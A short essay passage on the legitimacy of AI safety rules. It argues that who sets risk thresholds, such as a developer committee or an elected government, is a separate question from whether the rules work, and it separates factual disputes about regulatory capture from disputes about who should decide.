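Legitimacy is about who has the right to decide, and test results can't settle it. Suppose a committee of developers and an elected government both choose 20% as the limit in the hacking test. The two rules are equally strict, so someone who cares only about results won't mind who chose the number. But someone who thinks the public should decide how much risk it bears will still object to the committee's rule.

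The same person can support the state on one question and distrust it on another. China's test thresholds are precise, and its labelling standard became binding quickly enough to impress anyone judging by speed, but someone who objects to political censorship would still reject part of what the tests measure. Similarly, a rule from an elected American government might satisfy Californians but not Kenyans, even if it worked well.

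Arguments about capture often mix factual disagreements with disagreements about legitimacy. Critics told Axios that safety rules could entrench the biggest AI companies. Whether a given rule does that is a factual question, separate from the question of legitimacy, which is whether those companies should have a vote at all. Developers sometimes make the reverse mistake when they argue that officials don't understand the models, as if that settled who should choose how much danger other people accept.
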